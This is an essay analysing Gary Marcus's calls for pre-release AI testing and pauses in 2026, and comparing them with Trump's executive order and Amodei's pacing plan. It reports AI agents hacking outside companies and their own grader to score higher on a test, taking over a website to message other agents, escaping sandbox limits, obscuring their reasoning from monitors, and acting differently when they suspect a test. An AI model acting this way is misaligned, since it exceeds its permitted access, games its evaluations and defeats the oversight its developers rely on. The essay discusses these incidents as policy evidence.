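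In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing new models. Marcus thought officials had done their best within the limits of the presidency, but he told Beres that the order "doesn't really have teeth". President Trump later revoked it, but his administration returned to testing in 2026. Platformer attributed the return to Mythos, whose hacking ability officials regarded as a threat to national security.

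Trump was due to sign a new order in May 2026, with the leaders of the big AI companies invited to the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in Lawfare that the text was so deferential to the industry that it disclaimed any mandatory authority, yet it still "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". Trump signed a revised version on 2 June.

Marcus welcomed the order the same day in *When dreams for AI sanity come true*. He recalled that "preflight checks" had been first on the list he gave Kennedy three years earlier, and wrote that the order went very much along those lines. He added that he couldn't take credit for causing it, but that it was "thrilling to see a dream come true".

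Trump's AI executive order only partly resembles what Marcus proposed. He had wanted scientists from outside government and industry to check mass-audience products for a wide range of harms, while the order provides for officials to examine the most capable models, mainly for cybersecurity. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency runs the benchmarks, which are classified, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

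The order also leaves out the power to block a release. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* pointed out that the text expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, whereas under this order a company can decline to take part, or hear the government's concerns and release its model anyway.

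Marcus had reached much the same judgement within two weeks. In *The White House’s shambolic AI policy*, he still thought it "fantastic" that the order encouraged testing, but he called that part too weak, voluntary and too narrow. He wrote that companies could ignore it, which defeated the purpose. His first reaction is understandable, since he had made the same request for three years, but the second better reflects what he had asked for.

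Outside the voluntary scheme, the government restricted Anthropic's model Fable after the company released it that summer and later lifted the restrictions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). Those restrictions were closer to the recall Marcus proposed than anything in the June order.

An official told CBS News in August that the administration had completed the testing framework (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not learn from it what evidence the government considers enough, a question Marcus had also left open. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should not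 have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" when it could demand verifiable evidence.

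## What should be paused: training, deployment, a company or a technology

Marcus has backed five AI pauses since 2023, each of which would stop something different. In February 2023, Marcus and Rempel Garner proposed a deployment pause, in which companies would stop releasing risky new systems to the general public but continue research. A month later he signed the pause letter, which asked for a training pause to halt the building of more powerful models. In September 2026 he singled out one company in *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026), and five days later he turned to the whole technology in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). On 5 October, while the New York City Council was holding a hearing on AI, he called for a pause on generative AI until people can control it.

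| Date | What stops | Who enforces it | What ends it | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Wide release of risky new AI, such as chatbots for hundreds of millions of people | Governments, with severe penalties for misuse | A framework that ensures safety | Research under ethical and safety rules |
| March 2023 (pause letter) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | The passing of at least six months | Other AI research and the use of existing models |
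| 4 September 2026 | OpenAI | Congress or the White House | For Marcus, new leadership | Work at other companies |
| 9 September 2026 | Building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust | Preferably governments; failing them, the public, through a boycott | Reliable systems and better political answers | Deterministic AI, such as search engines |
| 5 October 2026 | Generative AI | Not stated | Human control over it | Not stated |

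In their February 2023 essay, Marcus and Rempel Garner argued that leaving the companies alone would be foolhardy after the experience of social media. They also rejected an outright ban, which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed, because it could deprive humanity of a technology that might transform science and medicine. Their "Goldilocks choice" between the two borrowed from drug approval and from the ethics boards that vet research on people. They warned that loose oversight had once let thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, reach the public.

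By September 2026 Marcus wanted companies to pause "building (or at least deploying)" untrustworthy AI. If only deployment were paused, a company could still train bigger models and run them on its own computers. A training pause would stop this research, which Marcus had told senators in 2023 should continue, to keep pace with foreign rivals.

The events of 2026 are a good reason to consider pausing more than public release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They did so during OpenAI's own testing, so a ban on wide release would not have stopped them. The safety review that Marcus had proposed to the Senate would not have stopped them either, because it would have taken place just before release.

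### A pause for one company

Marcus began *Pause OpenAI, now* by standing by his calmer views that OpenAI had switched off some guardrails for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, that good security practice could probably have prevented the attack, and that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, probably wasn't AGI. But OpenAI's judgement frightened him. Researchers can sometimes catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works. Astra made this harder, and Marcus wrote that OpenAI released it even though the company's own data showed the problem. He had also just learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over a website in Germany and used it to post messages for other agents. People at the company had reportedly known about this for weeks without disclosing it.

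Marcus wanted Congress or the White House to shut OpenAI down, "at least for a while". He suggested receivership as a model, in which an outsider takes control of a company, usually one close to bankruptcy, until it has dealt with its main problems. He would not trust OpenAI until it had replaced Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. At the end of the post, he made the smaller request that Congress investigate whether OpenAI needed sanctions or a pause.

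New leaders might make OpenAI more open about its accidents, but they would not make language models more reliable, and unreliability is the fault Marcus has stressed since 2023. OpenAI's rivals would also carry on. Downes (2026), commenting on Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. That argument applies to OpenAI too, although it is convenient for Anthropic because it explains why the company does not stop on its own. In the essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Marcus called the problem "systemic".

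### The argument for a boycott

Marcus wrote his boycott essay after warnings from inside Anthropic had spread widely online. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Marcus argued as follows:

1. Systems built on LLMs are too unreliable to trust. They are not too clever.
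2. Companies have nevertheless given them access to the internet and growing power over the outside world.
3. The companies have no serious plan for reducing the risks.
4. The government has no plan either, and it is too close to the industry to act.
5. The public should therefore boycott generative AI.

He called the boycott a "last but possibly necessary resort". He did not want a permanent ban on AI, or even on superintelligence, and would lift the pause once the laboratories had fixed their own problems.

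None of this depends on human extinction, which Marcus considers unlikely. He thinks people are too scattered, diverse and resilient for machines to wipe out, although a fight might cause casualties. He does take the risk of catastrophe seriously, for example from pathogens that AI has helped to design, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, or hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. In a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he wrote that Coxon was "exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon", but he found the account of attitudes inside the laboratories plausible and disconcerting.

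Marcus's argument from resilience is reasonable for wars and hacks but weaker for pathogens, since a disease can spread to people wherever they live. But his case for a pause doesn't depend on that argument, because a catastrophe that left most of humanity alive could still justify one.

Marcus calls the AI he wants to pause "incorrigible", meaning that people cannot trust it or align it to human values. AI safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for a system that resists its developers' attempts to correct it, retrain it or switch it off. A chatbot that invents court cases but can be switched off is incorrigible only in Marcus's sense. Since he considers LLMs "never trustworthy", his label covers every product with an LLM at its core. A reader who knows only the technical meaning could think he wanted to pause far fewer systems.

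### Are the systems too unreliable to trust?

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that internet access makes these systems dangerous. The attacks by OpenAI's agents were not the only ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a test, and Anthropic reported the same month that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The harm was small in both cases, but Amodei feared that more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

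These incidents fit Marcus's diagnosis less well. He has long compared LLMs to bulls in a china shop, powerful but reckless. But OpenAI's agents did not get into Hugging Face by accident. Amodei described a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They pursued the wrong goal skillfully, and more skill would have made them more dangerous. Marcus can reply that a system which ignores its makers' limits is unreliable by definition. That is fair, but it means cleverness is part of the problem after all, so reducing factual errors would not be enough to justify ending the pause.

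Later results suggest that developers can reduce some of this behaviour quickly. Help Net Security reported in November on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, did so in 3.1 per cent. That drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody knows how to make LLMs behave better. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often produced text saying that it might be in a test, and a model that behaves well because a situation looks like a test may behave differently in real use. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

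If developers cannot make LLMs reliable, Marcus wants them to go "back to square one" and make determinism their central mission. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. He pointed out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website on its own. But route planners aren't used to write and run their own code, so their good record is partly due to how little they can do. Determinism also does not guarantee reliability. A deterministic program with a bug repeats the same mistake every time, and engineers can remove most of the randomness from an LLM without making its answers more accurate.

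Starting over would also mean giving up a lot, because classical AI never produced mathematics on the scale that an unreleased OpenAI model has. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the model in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project found that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

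One compromise, modeled on the proof-checking code, is to have an LLM propose ideas and a deterministic program reject the bad ones. Marcus might welcome this, since he has credited hybrids of language models and symbolic AI with recent progress. It works well in mathematics because a program can decide whether a formal proof is valid, but no program can decide with the same certainty whether an agent should have logged in to somebody else's server.

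### The missing plan and the loss of faith in government

Marcus quoted the companies' own staff to show that the companies had no plan. Hubinger had written that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But Marcus does not expect superintelligence soon, so Hubinger's admission is weak evidence about the products Marcus wants to pause. Jakub Pachocki's warning about scaling at maximum speed is better evidence, because it concerned the systems OpenAI was building at the time. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Pachocki also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

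Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, observed in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had already held models back, though without any formal agreement. Siegler also gave the cynical explanations, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before going public.

Marcus wrote that he had "lost faith in our government". He had been optimistic when he testified in 2023, because the senators seemed to want to act, but nothing substantial had come to a vote. He was also dismayed that the White House had let OpenAI release Astra, which suggested to him that its reviewers were not even considering whether people could monitor a model's reasoning. He already had doubts in February 2023, when he and Rempel Garner wrote that most governments lacked the nimbleness, "or frankly knowledge", to keep up with AI. Yet as recently as June 2026,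 he had initially welcomed Trump's testing order.

Events after the essay mostly supported his view. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and that evening PBS News interviewed Marcus (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). Izaguirre (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" (*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). In early December VandeHei and Allen (2026) counted no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

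But Marcus was judging the federal government, and other authorities were more active. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the New York City Council wanted evidence from company representatives and whistleblowers to help it draft legislation. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) noted that Congress may change too, since Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

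Even if all his premises are true, a boycott is poorly targeted. It would reduce the companies' sales, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened in internal tests, which a company can pay for with investors' money. Unless people boycotted selectively, it would also punish careful and careless developers alike.

### A deal with China

Marcus expected critics to ask about China. He quoted the political commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin, who considered it "meaningless" for the United States to regulate itself while China kept advancing. He thought the answer was obvious: "It is time to make a deal with China." He also quoted the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that laboratories should be very sure China will build something dangerous before they treat that as a reason to build it themselves.

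Thompson raises a good challenge, but only a government can make the deal, and Marcus had just written that he had lost faith in his own government. A deal would also need a way for each country to check that the other had stopped. By November the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, and Amodei (2026) applauded this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline helps the two countries exchange warnings but does not require either to give anything up.

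The length of the pause matters as well. In 2023 FLI could argue that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), by late 2026 Amodei thought American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The pause Marcus now wanted had no fixed end. A halt to building could use up the American lead if China did not join. A deployment pause would use up less of it, which is perhaps the best argument for the words "or at least deploying".

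### Pausing and pacing

By 2026 many people inside the laboratories also wanted the means to slow AI development, but most did not want to use it yet. In July more than 1,200 employees signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for the US government's help in building tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quoted its central aim, to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

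Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, used a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing, in a comment Mowshowitz quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means keeping the brakes working and not attaching a rocket engine, or at least not one that nobody can turn off. The rocket engine represents AI that builds better AI. Marcus worries more about products that people already use, and those might be no more trustworthy even if the signatories got everything they asked for.

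Amodei went further than the July statement but still opposed a general pause. In September he wrote that pausing had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Using them for that would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for alignment research, but it doesn't address Marcus's main worries in 2023, which were misinformation, crime and the lack of rules. Governments could have used a pause to write some rules.

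In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believed that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits were great, and that companies could build it safely. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American earlier in the year that a pause was "literally impossible", partly because Elon Musk would never slow down. Giansiracusa also doubted that Amodei wanted to pause. Musk has since said he agrees that AI development needs to slow, though saying so doesn't commit him to anything.

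As Parekh summarised it, Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a release or a training run, and evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The law would block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

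Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei described these steps as experiments, so the company can drop them.

Amodei's plan is closer to the review Marcus described in 2023 than Trump's order is, because it includes the power to block a release, while the tests in the order are voluntary. Amodei's plan also covers internal use, which Marcus's review would have missed. The two men differ most over what should happen by default. Amodei would let development continue unless a rule or a tester stops it, but Marcus would stop it until somebody has shown that the systems are trustworthy. The choice between them depends largely on whether careful engineering can make LLMs safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second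 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that it can without really arguing for it. Marcus thinks the industry has no way to make them safe.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quoted his argument that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of such rules, but that they are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. Most of those models would be exempt if the plan covers only frontier companies. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier, because it would have to pay for evaluators and audits before it had much income.

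Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting Amodei set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Marcus, who has feared regulatory capture since 2023, has reason to share that suspicion. A general pause is less suspect because the leading companies would have the most to lose. Even so, VandeHei and Allen reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would now like to stop training new models entirely.
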